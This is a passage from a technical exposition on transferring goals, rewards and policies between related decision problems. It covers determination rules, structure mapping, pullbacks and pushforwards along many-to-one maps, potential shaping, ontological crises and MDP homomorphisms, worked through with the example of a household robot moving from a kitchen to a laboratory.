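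Davies and Russell call this relation determination. Let F(x) be the properties being compared and G(x) the property in question. F determines G if, for all x and y,

F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y).

If the source S and the target T agree on F, then G(T) = G(S). The reasoner doesn't need to know in advance which value of F goes with which value of G, so the source still provides new information. Someone who knows only that make, model and so on determine a car's value can learn the price from one sale. They would have no need to look at another car if they already knew that every such car was worth $3,500.

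Their program used this to work out what language a man called Jack speaks. Jack is British and six feet tall. The program could compare him with Giuseppe, an Italian man of the same height, or Jill, a shorter British woman. Giuseppe resembles Jack in more ways, but the program had a rule that nationality determines native language (except for the Swiss), so it chose Jill directly and concluded that Jack speaks English.

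For the household robot, let G be the value of putting a mug in a place, and let F be the place's job: keeping things cold, storing them at room temperature, ripening fruit or collecting ordinary rubbish. The shelf and the cabinet do the same job as the cupboard. The fruit bowl's job has no counterpart in the laboratory, and the drum does none of these jobs. F therefore groups the places exactly as f does, and the pullback gives the right values throughout its domain if and only if the job determines the value. This condition fails if the owner would value the shelf and the cabinet differently.

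Adding a property to F can repair this. If F also records whether chemicals are stored in the same place, the shelf still matches the cupboard and gets 0.4, while the cabinet no longer matches any kitchen place and gets no value. But if the cold store contains chemicals, it also stops matching the fridge. Each added property makes the determination rule more likely to be true but reduces the number of places it applies to, until a rule that compares every property is certain to be true but transfers nothing.

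The robot can't learn from the kitchen which properties to include. Each of the kitchen's four places does a different job, so no two of them could violate the rule that job determines value. The violation appears only in the laboratory, where the robot doesn't know the values. Davies and Russell assume that the rules a program receives are correct, and they leave open how it should acquire them. But they argue that people can often name the factors behind a decision before they can give a complete theory of it. The robot's owner may find it easier to answer "What matters when you choose where to put something?" than to assign a value to every place.

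Many useful rules, including the one about nationality and language, have exceptions. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) therefore defines uniformity, a statistical counterpart of determination, for reasoning with probabilities.

### Structure mapping between two games of football

Liu and Stone (2006), in *Value-Function-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning Using Structure Mapping*, applied the engine to learned values. They tested it on Keepaway, a simulated football exercise in which a team of keepers tries to keep the ball from a team of takers. The source task had three keepers and two takers, and the target task had four keepers and three takers. The keeper with the ball can hold it or pass to a particular teammate, so there are three actions in the source and four in the target. The agent observes 13 distances and angles in the source and 19 in the target.

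An agent that has learned the action values Q for the smaller game can use them as a starting point in the larger one, but it needs to know which variables and actions correspond. Liu and Stone's maps go from target to source, as f does, because the target usually has more variables and actions.

They described each action by a diagram of which variables affect which others a moment later. Each link in the diagram has a type, such as "no change" or "decrease". When a keeper holds the ball, for instance, the distance to the nearest taker decreases. The diagrams contain no probabilities. The program matches links of compatible types, combines consistent matches, and searches for the combination with the best score. For each pair of matched variables, the score is

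matched links / (source links + target links − matched links).

If a source variable has three outgoing links, a target variable has four, and three of them match, the score is 3/(3 + 4 − 3) = 0.75. Mapping the three-against-two game as source to the four-against-three game as target gave a total score of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reverse mapping scored 0.79, because the total is divided by the size of the target and the smaller game can match only part of the larger one.

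The one-to-one rule left some of the target's variables and actions without partners. Liu and Stone matched each of these to the source partner with which it scored best, even if that partner was already matched. They justified this by imagining that the source contains an extra copy of whatever they reused. The final map is therefore many-to-one, which is unavoidable when four actions correspond to three.

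For the variables that the agent observes, the resulting map was identical to one that Taylor, Stone and Liu had written by hand the year before. Because the handmade map had already transferred values successfully, Liu and Stone ran no new learning experiments. They showed that, in one family of closely related games, a program can recover a map that experts consider right. Matching the game with two keepers and one taker to the game with two of each took less than half a minute, but the main comparison took more than a day on a 2006 desktop computer.

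The method also assumes that rewards have related meanings in the two tasks. In both games, the keepers try to keep the ball. The larger game also provides its own rewards, so further learning can correct a poor starting value, whereas the household robot gets no such correction.

### Who writes the descriptions?

Structure mapping depends on descriptions that somebody has to write. Liu and Stone based their diagrams on their knowledge of football and of the takers' strategy. They also added variables that the learning agent never sees, because the original variables made the diagrams awkward to specify. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected in 1992 that people put so much creativity into the structure-mapping engine's input that the intelligence lies there, not in the engine.

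The wording of a description can change the result. RED(block) and COLOUR(block) = RED are logically equivalent, but Falkenhainer and colleagues acknowledge that the engine handles them differently. It treats RED as an attribute, which it ignores in an analogy unless a larger structure contains it. It treats COLOUR as a function, which it can match with a different function. In the laboratory, the engine would ignore LOCKED(cabinet), while KEEPS-AWAY(cabinet, visitors, solvents) could determine the match. It would also ignore a warning such as FLAMMABLE(solvent) unless somebody connected it to a consequence, which is a serious weakness when the goal depends on safety.

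Falkenhainer and colleagues knew that anyone could make the engine succeed by adjusting it for each example. They used fixed sets of matching rules for all their psychological simulations, and by 1989 they had run the engine on more than 40 examples. This answers the objection that they tuned the rules, but they could still have tuned the descriptions given to the engine. Forbus, Gentner and others defended a general-purpose matcher in a 1998 reply to Chalmers, French and Hofstadter. In 2008, Turney built a program that follows the same theory without hand-coded descriptions, but he accepted that the criticism still applied to it.

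Copycat, by Hofstadter and Mitchell, builds its descriptions while it searches for a match. Methods that match settings by distances need no list of relations. *ASPECT*, a 2026 method, leaves much of the describing to a language model, which lists how two tasks differ. This saves labour, but the robot can still account for the fact that solvents burn only if the description includes it.

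## Should a goal be pulled back or pushed forward along a map with no inverse?

No matter who supplies the map f from laboratory to kitchen, the robot still has to use it to transfer values. Pulling back transfers them against f, from kitchen to laboratory, and pushing forward transfers them along f, from laboratory to kitchen.

The map f sends two places to the cupboard and none to the fruit bowl, so it has no inverse, and pushing values forward requires decisions that pulling them back doesn't. If f paired every place in one room with exactly one place in the other, the robot could use either operation, because pulling kitchen values back along f would give the same result as pushing them forward along its inverse.

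### From the kitchen to the laboratory

Let R(y) be the value of kitchen place y. The pullback, written R∘f, gives laboratory place x the value R(f(x)). The cold store gets 1, the shelf and the cabinet get 0.4 each, and the waste bin gets 0. This requires no further choice, because f maps each place in its domain to exactly one kitchen place.

Now suppose the cold store is full and the robot is holding a bottle of flammable solvent that the owner wants in the locked cabinet. The shelf and the cabinet have the same value, so the robot may well use the shelf if it is nearer. Changing the kitchen values can't fix this, because the shelf and the cabinet both inherit whatever value R gives the cupboard. The owner would have to change f or describe the kitchen in more detail, for example by counting a cupboard with a child lock as a separate place.

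Merging situations does no harm when the person giving the goal doesn't care about the difference between them. In *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions*, Edwards, Sood and Isbell (2017) trained a network to reward an agent in a maze for reaching a room of a particular colour, with the goal given as a picture of a hand sign for the colour's first letter. Many positions in the green room match the same sign, and any of them will do. The network gave its highest reward to the right sign 98% of the time for states it had not seen before, compared with 34% for random guessing. It learned from matched pairs of states and signs, so the researchers had to know which sign matched each training state.

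### From the laboratory to the kitchen

In the reverse transfer, the owner has set values for the laboratory, and the robot has to transfer them to the kitchen. The laboratory is now the source and the kitchen is the target, but f still maps laboratory places to kitchen places. Let L(x) be the value of laboratory place x: 1 for the cold store, 0.1 for the shelf, 0.7 for the cabinet and 0 for the waste bin.

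| Kitchen place | Laboratory values that arrive there | Maximum | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cupboard | 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fruit bowl | None | – | – | – |
| Bin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum and minimum are the two best approximations to an exact transfer, one from above and one from below. Let L⁺(y) be the maximum of L over the fibre of y (the laboratory places that f sends to y) and L⁻(y) the minimum. For every kitchen goal R,

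L⁺ ≤ R exactly when L ≤ R∘f,

R ≤ L⁻ exactly when R∘f ≤ L,

where ≤ has to hold at every place. For the cupboard, the first line says that R(cupboard) is at least 0.7 exactly when it is at least as large as both 0.1 and 0.7. The second line works the same way with the minimum.

L⁺ is the lowest kitchen goal whose pullback gives every laboratory place at least the value L gives it. L⁻ is the highest kitchen goal whose pullback gives every laboratory place at most that value. Applying the pullback's left adjoint to L gives L⁺, and applying its right adjoint gives L⁻. *Adjointness in Foundations* (Lawvere, 1969) explains that adjoints are unique if they exist, so f and the ordering of values determine both adjoints. *Introductory notes on real-enriched categories* (2024) points out that when a map between two ordered sets is invertible and preserves order both ways, its inverse is both its left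 and its right adjoint. This is why the choice of direction doesn't matter when f has an inverse.

The average satisfies neither inequality. Pulled back, 0.4 overvalues the shelf by 0.3 and undervalues the cabinet by 0.3. As with invariant models, the average has the lowest mean squared error, which is 0.09 if the two places matter equally, compared with 0.18 for either the maximum or the minimum. But computing the average requires weights, which f doesn't determine. If the robot uses the shelf nine times as often as the cabinet, the average falls from 0.4 to 0.16.

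The right rule depends on which mistake is worse. A robot that is only listing places to check can use the maximum. If it will act without checking and an overvalued place could be dangerous, the minimum is safer.

Shiebler (2022), in *Kan Extensions in Data Science and Machine Learning*, measured the same trade-off in a classifier that tells shirts from T-shirts in small pictures. He built it with Kan extensions, which generalise the maximum and minimum constructions to settings with more structure. The permissive version, which corresponds to the maximum, recognised every shirt in the training data but only 61% of the T-shirts. The strict version, which corresponds to the minimum, recognised every T-shirt but only about 70% of the shirts. The inequalities guarantee results only for the cases used in the construction. On new pictures, the permissive version missed 18% of the shirts and the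 strict version mistook 16% of the T-shirts for shirts.

No laboratory place maps to the fruit bowl, so its fibre is empty. By convention, the maximum of an empty collection is the lowest value allowed and the minimum is the highest. If values run from 0 to 1, the maximum rule gives the fruit bowl 0 and the minimum rule gives it 1. The minimum rule, which is meant to be cautious, therefore rates the fruit bowl as highly as the fridge. The rule's guarantee still holds, because no laboratory place maps there to be overvalued. A designer can avoid the problem by applying either rule only where the fibre has at least one member, and leaving the fruit bowl without a value.

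### Which goals survive a round trip?

Pushing the laboratory goal forward to the kitchen and then pulling it back recovers the original goal exactly when that goal is constant on fibres, so that laboratory places with the same kitchen partner have the same value.

If L has a single value c throughout a fibre, then its maximum, minimum and average there are all c, and pulling back returns c to every member. Conversely, any pullback along f has the form R∘f, which gives the same value to all members of a fibre. If the pullback equals L, then L must also be constant on each fibre.

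The laboratory goal fails because 0.1 and 0.7 differ. No other rule for combining them would help, since the converse doesn't depend on how the robot computed R. Constancy on fibres is a form of Davies and Russell's determination rule, which here requires that a place's kitchen partner determine its value.

A round trip in the other direction loses something different. If the robot pulls the original kitchen goal back to the laboratory and pushes it forward again, the fridge, cupboard and bin recover their values, but the fruit bowl's 0.1 is lost.

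The average can also hide a failure from anyone who looks only at the kitchen. The laboratory values 0.1 and 0.7 average to 0.4, the cupboard's original value, but so do 0.4 and 0.4. Many laboratory goals therefore average to the same kitchen goal. Of these, the pullback gives the one that assigns the same value to the shelf and the cabinet, which is a sensible default only if the owner has no reason to value them differently.

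### Goals as sets of acceptable outcomes

Often a goal is a set of acceptable outcomes. For the solvent, let the set A contain only the locked cabinet. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) describes the possible transfers with apples and buckets, where f puts each apple in a bucket. Pulling back a set of buckets gives all the apples in them. Pushing forward a set of apples gives either the buckets that contain at least one of them or the buckets whose apples are all in the set.

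The cupboard contains some member of A, because f sends the cabinet there, but not every laboratory place that f sends to the cupboard is in A. The two images of A are therefore

- some member: the cupboard;
- every member: the fruit bowl, which qualifies because it has no laboratory partners that could fail the test.

If acceptable is coded as 1 and unacceptable as 0, these images are again the maximum and minimum. Lawvere identified "there exists" and "for all" as the two adjoints of substitution, which in logic corresponds to pulling back.

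Pulling the "some member" image back to the laboratory gives both the shelf and the cabinet, so the solvent may end up on the open shelf. Pulling back the "every member" image gives no places, so the robot has nowhere to put the bottle. A goal set comes back unchanged from the round trip only if it contains all or none of each fibre.

The cautious choice changes when the owner states a prohibition. If the shelf is forbidden, the safe rule is to avoid any kitchen place with some forbidden partner, which rules out the cupboard. Avoiding only places whose partners are all forbidden would allow the cupboard. A kitchen place has no partner in A exactly when all its partners are outside A, so swapping permitted and forbidden places also swaps "some" and "every".

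### When the source goal is itself uncertain

So far the robot has known the source values. In practice it may have to infer them from what people do, and different rewards can explain the same behaviour. One common ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, and replace the reward R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Along an endless sequence of states, the added terms cancel in pairs. The γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, once the agent discounts it by γ. In a finite environment, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no policy can change that.

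Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies and showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other added reward is guaranteed to do so. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that two rewards that differ by potential shaping have the same optimal policies under any transition probabilities and any starting distribution. This matters for transfer because the laboratory's transition probabilities may differ from the kitchen's.

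Pulling back preserves the ambiguity in its harmless form. Let f send actions to actions as well as states to states. The pullback of R′ to a laboratory step from x to x′ by action a is

R(f(x), f(a), f(x′)) + γΦ(f(x′)) − Φ(f(x)).

This is the pullback of R, plus a shaping term with potential Φ∘f, so the robot gets the same optimal policies in the laboratory whichever version of the kitchen reward it inferred. The calculation requires the same γ in both settings. If a task has end states, where the potential must be 0, f must also map end states to end states.

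A pulled-back reward can go wrong if it leaves out the next state. Let Φ be 1 when a door is open and 0 when it is closed, with γ = 0.9. In the kitchen, pushing the closed cupboard door always opens it, so a designer who defines rewards by state and action alone would give pushing a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. In the laboratory, the cabinet is locked, but the pulled-back reward still gives the robot 0.9 for every push. If the reward also depends on the next state, a push that leaves the door closed earns 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.

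Recording the next state also causes a problem. The cupboard door in the kitchen always opens, so behaviour there can't reveal the reward for pushing a door that stays shut. An inference program could assign any number to that event without contradicting the data, and the event does happen in the laboratory. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version. A reward can be changed while its average over possible next states in the source stays the same. Wherever the target's transition probabilities differ, such a change can give an action any expected reward. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. A designer who leaves the next state out avoids this problem but gets the unwanted bonus for pushing the locked door, so neither way of writing the reward makes the transfer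 safe by itself if the dynamics differ.

Pushing forward can turn even potential shaping into a new goal. Suppose the laboratory reward is 0 everywhere, and we shape it with a potential that is 1 when an item is in the cabinet and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, moving the item from shelf to cabinet earns 0.9, and moving it back earns −1. Both moves map to the same kitchen action, taking an item out of the cupboard and putting it back. The maximum rule gives this action 0.9 every time, so the robot is rewarded in the kitchen for repeating a pointless action, even though it had no goal in the laboratory.

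### Pulling back what an agent has learned

An agent can pull back learned action values instead of a goal. Taylor, Stone and Liu (2007), in *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, did this for Keepaway, a simulated football exercise. An inter-task mapping has two parts, both running from the target task to the source task. The first, χ_X, maps the variables the agent observes, and the second, χ_A, maps its actions. In the four-against-three game, a keeper can pass to its third-closest teammate. The three-against-two game has no such pass, so χ_A maps this action to "pass to the second-closest teammate".

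One version of the method keeps the old values and adds a correction:

Q(s, a) = Q_source(χ_X(s), χ_A(a)) + Q_target(s, a).

The first term is a pullback, so it gives both passes the same value. The agent learns the second term, Q_target, from rewards in the larger game, which lets it tell the passes apart. Where the mapping is undefined, the agent uses Q_target alone.

In the main experiments, Taylor and colleagues used the same maps to copy learned weights into the new agents. Without transfer, the keepers took 30.8 simulated hours to reach an average of 11.5 seconds of possession. After 3,000 rounds of the smaller game, they needed 9.1 hours in the larger one, or 18.8 hours including the earlier practice. Worse maps also helped, with learning taking 10.3 hours when the researchers matched the third pass with holding the ball, and 12.0 hours when they left the new variables and actions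 unmatched. Transfer also helped from a game in which one player runs forward or jumps sideways to get past an opponent, although 15 of the 19 Keepaway variables had no counterpart in it.

We can learn little from these results about giving an agent a goal. Before any learning in the larger game, keepers held the ball for an average of 8.5 seconds without transfer and 8.9 seconds after 1,000 rounds of practice in the smaller game, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from faster learning afterwards, which used the larger game's own rewards. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why a poor map did no lasting harm. Starting a learner with values taken from a potential has the same effect on its updates as giving it the corresponding shaping rewards, which don't change the best policy. Keepaway values depend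 on actions as well as states, so the theorem doesn't cover them exactly.

### When the agent replaces its model of the world

An agent may need to transfer a goal when it finds a better model of the same world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists.

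The proposal is to pull the old utility function back along a map from the new model to the old one. The map is stochastic, meaning that it sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If M(y, x) is the probability that new state x corresponds to old state y, and U is the old utility, the new utility is

U′(x) = Σ M(y, x) U(y), with y running over the old states.

To find M, de Blanc also looks for a map N from old states to new ones, so that each model can simulate the other. If M translates a state of the new model into the old one, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and N translates the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings.

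Write T₀ and T₁ for the tables of transition probabilities in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ for their tables of sensor probabilities. The program chooses M and N to minimise

Σ [D(T₁, N T₀ M) + D(T₀, M T₁ N)] + D(A₁, A₀ M) + D(A₀, A₁ N),

where the sum runs over actions and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over states. (The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words, because the printed formula multiplies tables of incompatible sizes.)

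De Blanc tested this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers there are five cells. It can move left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. In the best of ten runs, M matched the new ends with the old ends, the second new cell with the second old cell, and the fourth new cell with the third old cell. It split the middle new cell almost equally between the second and third old cells. The new utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

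The test is easy because the agent can sense directly that it has reached its goal. If it had wanted to stand in the second of the four cells, the same M would give utility 1 to the second new cell and about 0.5 to the middle one. Nothing in either model shows whether 0.5 is the right value for the middle cell. De Blanc notes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true of the four old cells, which each return to themselves with a probability of at least 85%, but the new middle cell does so with a probability of only 28%.

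De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and the search for M and N found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves. The formula for choosing M also doesn't include utility. It favours maps that predict movements and sensor readings well, even if they merge states that the owner values differently. And for every new state, M must assign the old states probabilities that sum to 1, so it can't represent a new state as having no counterpart. In the laboratory, it would have to map the hazardous-waste drum to some mixture of kitchen places.

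*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes stating the goal as a specification that the agent matches to objects in whatever model it learns. The specification "behind a locked door" would pick out the solvent cabinet and exclude the shelf without a map to the kitchen. But somebody has to think of that specification beforehand, and the agent has to recognise a locked door in a model that its programmers didn't write.

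## When does a many-to-one map between decision problems preserve the best behaviour?

A pulled-back goal specifies what the robot should value in the laboratory, but the robot still has to work out how to act there. If it already knows the best way to act in the kitchen, it could find the kitchen situation that matches its own, look up the best action there, and take a corresponding laboratory action. This gives the best behaviour in the laboratory if the map is an MDP homomorphism. Such a map can merge many laboratory situations into one kitchen situation, so it needs no inverse, but it must preserve rewards and the probabilities of moving between merged situations.

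### Equal rewards and matching probabilities

The standard definition comes from Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. Let M be the fuller MDP (the laboratory) and M′ the simpler one (the kitchen). The state map f sends each laboratory state to a kitchen state. For each laboratory state s, an action map g_s sends the actions available in s to those available in f(s). The action map depends on the state because the same kitchen action can correspond to different laboratory movements in different places. For example, pulling the door of the cold store and sliding the door of the cabinet might both correspond to opening a door in the kitchen.

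For every laboratory state s, action a and kitchen state y, a homomorphism must satisfy

R(s, a) = R′(f(s), g_s(a)),

P′(f(s), g_s(a), y) = Σ P(s, a, s′), with s′ running over the fibre of y.

The first condition requires matched actions to earn the same reward. The second requires the probability of reaching a state in the target problem to equal the total probability of reaching the states that map to it, called its fibre. If the cupboard's fibre consists of the shelf and the cabinet, and a laboratory action leads to them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the matching kitchen action must lead to the cupboard with probability 0.8.

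The maps must also be surjective, which means that f reaches every kitchen state and g_s reaches every action available in f(s). And f must cover every laboratory state, so we leave out the hazardous-waste drum here. (Partial homomorphisms, which cover only some states, need a separate rule for the rest.)

### Why the best values agree

The proof uses value iteration. The method starts with the immediate rewards as Q and repeats the one-step backup, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted average of the best Q-value in each possible next state.

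In round 0, which counts only the immediate reward, the two MDPs agree because matched actions earn the same reward. Suppose they still agree after round m − 1. The best value available from s′ is then the best value available from f(s′), because the action map at s′ reaches every action there. All the states in a fibre therefore have the same best value, and only the total probability of reaching the fibre matters. By the second condition, that total is the kitchen's probability P′. So the two MDPs agree after round m too, and since the rounds converge to the best values,

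Q*(s, a) = Q′*(f(s), g_s(a)).

The fruit bowl shows why the action maps must be surjective. No laboratory place maps to it, so no laboratory action corresponds to putting something there. If putting a pear in the bowl were the best action, no behaviour in the laboratory could achieve the kitchen's best value, and the proof would fail. The robot can remove the bowl from its model of the kitchen before comparing the kitchen with the laboratory, but this also removes any goal that involves the bowl.

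To lift a kitchen policy π′ to the laboratory, the robot gives each laboratory action the probability

π(s, a) = π′(f(s), g_s(a)) / n,

where n is the number of actions in s that g_s sends to the same kitchen action. If the kitchen policy always opens the door, and two laboratory movements both count as opening it, the robot chooses each half the time. Any other split would work, and Ravindran divides the probability evenly only so that each policy has a single lifted version. Since matched actions have equal best values, lifting a best policy for the kitchen gives a best policy for the laboratory.

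### A gridworld with a diagonal

*SMDP Homomorphisms* (Ravindran and Barto, 2003) uses a gridworld that is symmetric about the diagonal from south-west to north-east. Suppose the grid is 5 × 5 and the goal is in the north-east corner. Let A be the cell in column 2 and row 4, counting from the south-west corner, and let B be its mirror image in column 4 and row 2.

Going east from A and going north from B each bring the agent one step closer to the goal, so the homomorphism maps A and B to a single cell and both moves to "east". It also maps going west from A and going south from B to "west". Merging every cell with its mirror image reduces the grid from 25 cells to 15.

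Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for the step that reaches the goal, and γ = 0.9. From A, the goal is four steps away, so going east is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. Going west makes the trip two steps longer, so it is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The corresponding moves from B have the same values, so an agent that has solved the 15-cell grid doesn't need to calculate them again. On the diagonal, north and east lead to mirror-image cells, so they become one action. A lifted policy chooses each half the time.

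The reduction depends on the action maps. Ordinary bisimulation compares each action only with itself, and east from A is not like east from B, so bisimulation can't shrink this grid at all.

### Merging without a symmetry

Reflection in the diagonal is a homomorphism from the 25-cell grid to itself, and its state map and action maps all have inverses. Ravindran calls such a map an automorphism, and the automorphisms of an MDP form its symmetry group. Merging all the state-action pairs that a group of automorphisms carries into one another always gives a homomorphism, so merging by symmetry is a special case of homomorphism.

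Not every homomorphism comes from a symmetry, as a small example of Ravindran's shows. An agent starts in state S and has only one action, which takes it to A, B or C with equal probability. From any of these, the next step takes it to the goal and earns a reward of 1. Swapping A, B and C in any way leaves the task unchanged, so they can be merged into one state. If the probabilities of reaching them are instead 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, no swap is a symmetry, but merging them is still a homomorphism, because the agent reaches one of them with probability 1 and the next step and reward are the same from all three.

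A homomorphism can therefore preserve the best behaviour even when it doesn't come from a group of symmetries, as the kitchen and laboratory example requires. In practice, though, Ravindran found that most useful reductions did come from symmetries, which are easier to notice.

### How hard is it to find the smallest version?

The MDP that a homomorphism produces is called an image of the original. Ravindran gives an algorithm for finding the smallest image, adapted from earlier work by Dean and Givan. The algorithm first groups state-action pairs by reward. It then looks for a group whose members have different probabilities of leading to some group of states, splits it, and repeats until no such group remains.

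In one worked example, an MDP has four states with two actions each. Grouping the eight state-action pairs by reward gives three groups, with rewards of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The zero-reward group mixes a state that the agent always leaves with one that it never leaves, so the algorithm splits that group. The resulting image has three states and four state-action pairs.

The running time grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and to the square of the number of final groups, so the algorithm is fast relative to the length of a description that lists every state. It would therefore be misleading to call the problem NP-hard (at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast solution) without saying how the MDP is described. A list of every state can be enormous, though, since 20 yes-or-no features give more than a million states. Ravindran and Barto warn that searching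 for general homomorphisms directly among such features leads to a combinatorial explosion unless the designer knows something about the structure of the task.

### When the reward is the missing part

The algorithm and the proof both start from the rewards, but in goal transfer the robot doesn't have the laboratory reward R. It can't check whether matched actions earn equal rewards, so it has to use that condition as a definition and set R(s, a) equal to R′(f(s), g_s(a)). This is the pullback again, now with actions included. The theorem still applies, but it guarantees only that the lifted policy is best for the pulled-back reward, which may not be what the owner wants.

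The condition on probabilities doesn't involve rewards, so the robot can test it by acting, but this test is a poor guide to the goal. A cold store that the laboratory reserves for blood samples may work just like a fridge, so the map passes the test even though milk doesn't belong there. If the cold store has a stiff door that often needs a second pull, the map fails the test, even though the cold store may still be the right place for the enzyme.

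Probabilities alone also leave too many maps to choose from. Without rewards, Ravindran's algorithm would start with all state-action pairs in one group. Every action leads to some state in that group with probability 1, so the algorithm would stop immediately and merge the whole laboratory into a single state. Even when f has to reach every kitchen place, several maps can still fit. If the kitchen has an oven that opens and closes just like the fridge, the robot can swap the two in its map and still pass every test of movement, but a different laboratory place then gets the fridge's value.

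### One map for many rewards

A homomorphism that satisfies both conditions may still fail when the owner changes the goal. If the goal of the gridworld moves to the north-west corner, the cells and moves stay the same, but A is now two steps from the goal and B is six, so merging them would give the wrong values. An agent that learned its map from the old goal would have to learn a new one.

Wolfe and Barto (2006), in *Decision Tree Methods for Finding Reusable MDP Homomorphisms*, looked for maps that an agent can keep when its task changes. Their approach replaces the reward with an output function y(s, a), which picks out the aspects of a situation that might matter, such as where an object is. The map must preserve these outputs and the transition probabilities:

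y(s, a) = y′(f(s), g_s(a)).

Let r be any rule that assigns a reward to each output. Applying r to both sides gives equal rewards, so the map is also a homomorphism for r. The agent can therefore use the same map for every reward that depends only on the output.

In *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms*, Wolfe and Barto apply this to a blocks world, a simulated table on which an agent stacks blocks. If the output is the position of a chosen block, the same map works for any target position for that block, but not for a goal that depends on the block's colour, unless the output also includes colour.

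They also tested worlds in which some blocks behave differently. When there were three blocks and the blue ones were more slippery, their algorithm correctly found two types of block. Policies for one type didn't carry over to the other, but Wolfe and Barto point out that the goal did, because moving a block to a given position is the same goal whether or not the block is slippery. Only the method and the chance of success change. A goal stated in terms of outputs can therefore carry over even when a difference in dynamics rules out lifting a policy, which is encouraging for the laboratory with the stiff door.

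The robot's designer still has to choose the outputs. The pulled-back goal is right only if the outputs determine what the owner would value. This condition is Davies and Russell's determination rule with y in place of F. The same trade-off applies, because a more detailed y supports more goals but leaves fewer laboratory places with a match in the kitchen.

### How much does an approximate map lose?

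Real settings rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, and a robot that estimates probabilities from experience would almost never find two that are equal. Ravindran and Barto's *Approximate Homomorphisms* (2004) therefore allows a map to merge actions that behave slightly differently, and gives the image a weighted average of their rewards and probabilities. For example, if going east from A succeeds 90% of the time and going north from B succeeds 80% of the time, a simple average gives the merged action a success rate of 85%.

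The best policy for this averaged image may not be best for the original MDP, but its loss has a limit. Three quantities determine it:

- K_r, the largest difference between an action's true reward and its reward in the image;
- K_p, the largest difference between an action's true probabilities and those in the image, adding up the absolute differences over all image states;
- δ, the highest reward in the image minus the lowest.

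Following the lifted policy instead of the best one then costs at most

2/(1 − γ) · (K_r + γ/(1 − γ) · δ · K_p/2).

The expression in the large brackets bounds the error from looking one step ahead. K_r is the error in the immediate reward. K_p/2 is the amount of probability that is misplaced in the image, and each misplaced unit can add at most δ/(1 − γ) to the error, the largest possible difference between the values of two states. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the errors over all later steps, as in the bound for a wrongly assumed symmetry. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the one it rejects.

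In the gridworld, suppose that moves east succeed 90% of the time and moves north 80%, that moves south and west always succeed, and that a failed move leaves the agent where it is. This time the agent gets 1 for every step it begins in the goal cell and nothing elsewhere, so K_r = 0 and δ = 1. The image's 85% is off by 0.05 for success and by 0.05 for failure, so K_p = 0.1. The bound depends heavily on the discount factor:

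| γ | Highest possible value | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 38 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 990 |

At γ = 0.5, the guarantee is useful because the agent can lose at most a tenth of the highest value. At γ = 0.95, the bound is higher than any value the agent could have had. At γ = 1, Ravindran and Barto note that the loss can be unlimited in some tasks.

The actual loss in this example is zero for every γ in the table, because the lifted policy always moves closer to the goal and every route that does so needs the same number of successful moves east and north, in any order. The bound is high because it allows for misplaced probability reducing value by as much as the gap between the best and worst possible states, whereas a failed move only leaves the agent one cell behind. At γ = 0.9, neighbouring cells in the image differ in value by at most 1.2,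 and using 1.2 instead of 10 for the gap lowers the bound from 9 to about 1.

Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008), in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, use this idea to define a distance between states. (This Taylor is not the one who worked on Keepaway.) The distance between two actions combines the difference in their rewards with the Wasserstein distance between their outcomes, so confusing two similar outcomes adds little to the distance. To compare two states, the method matches each action in either state with the closest action in the other and takes the largest of these distances. This distance is zero exactly when some homomorphism merges the two states, and after scaling it is at least the difference between their best values. The 2004 bound follows as a special case.

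They tried it on a cross-shaped gridworld with a rewarded centre and four arms of six cells each. The natural image has seven states, one for the centre and one for each distance from it. As the researchers loosened the tolerance for merging, their method quickly reduced the 25 states to six or seven. A distance that requires identical actions merged far fewer states, and tended to merge neighbouring cells first, even though these can behave differently. But the new distance takes a lot of computation, and it needs the rewards of both states.

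The missing reward is a problem here too. If the laboratory's probabilities match the kitchen's exactly, then K_p = 0 and the bound becomes 2K_r/(1 − γ), where K_r is now the largest difference between the pulled-back reward and the one the owner has in mind. If the robot gives the cabinet 0.4 and the owner would give it 0, K_r is at least 0.4, and at γ = 0.9 the bound is at least 8. The robot can estimate K_p by acting in the laboratory, but it has to ask someone to estimate K_r.

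### Learning the map

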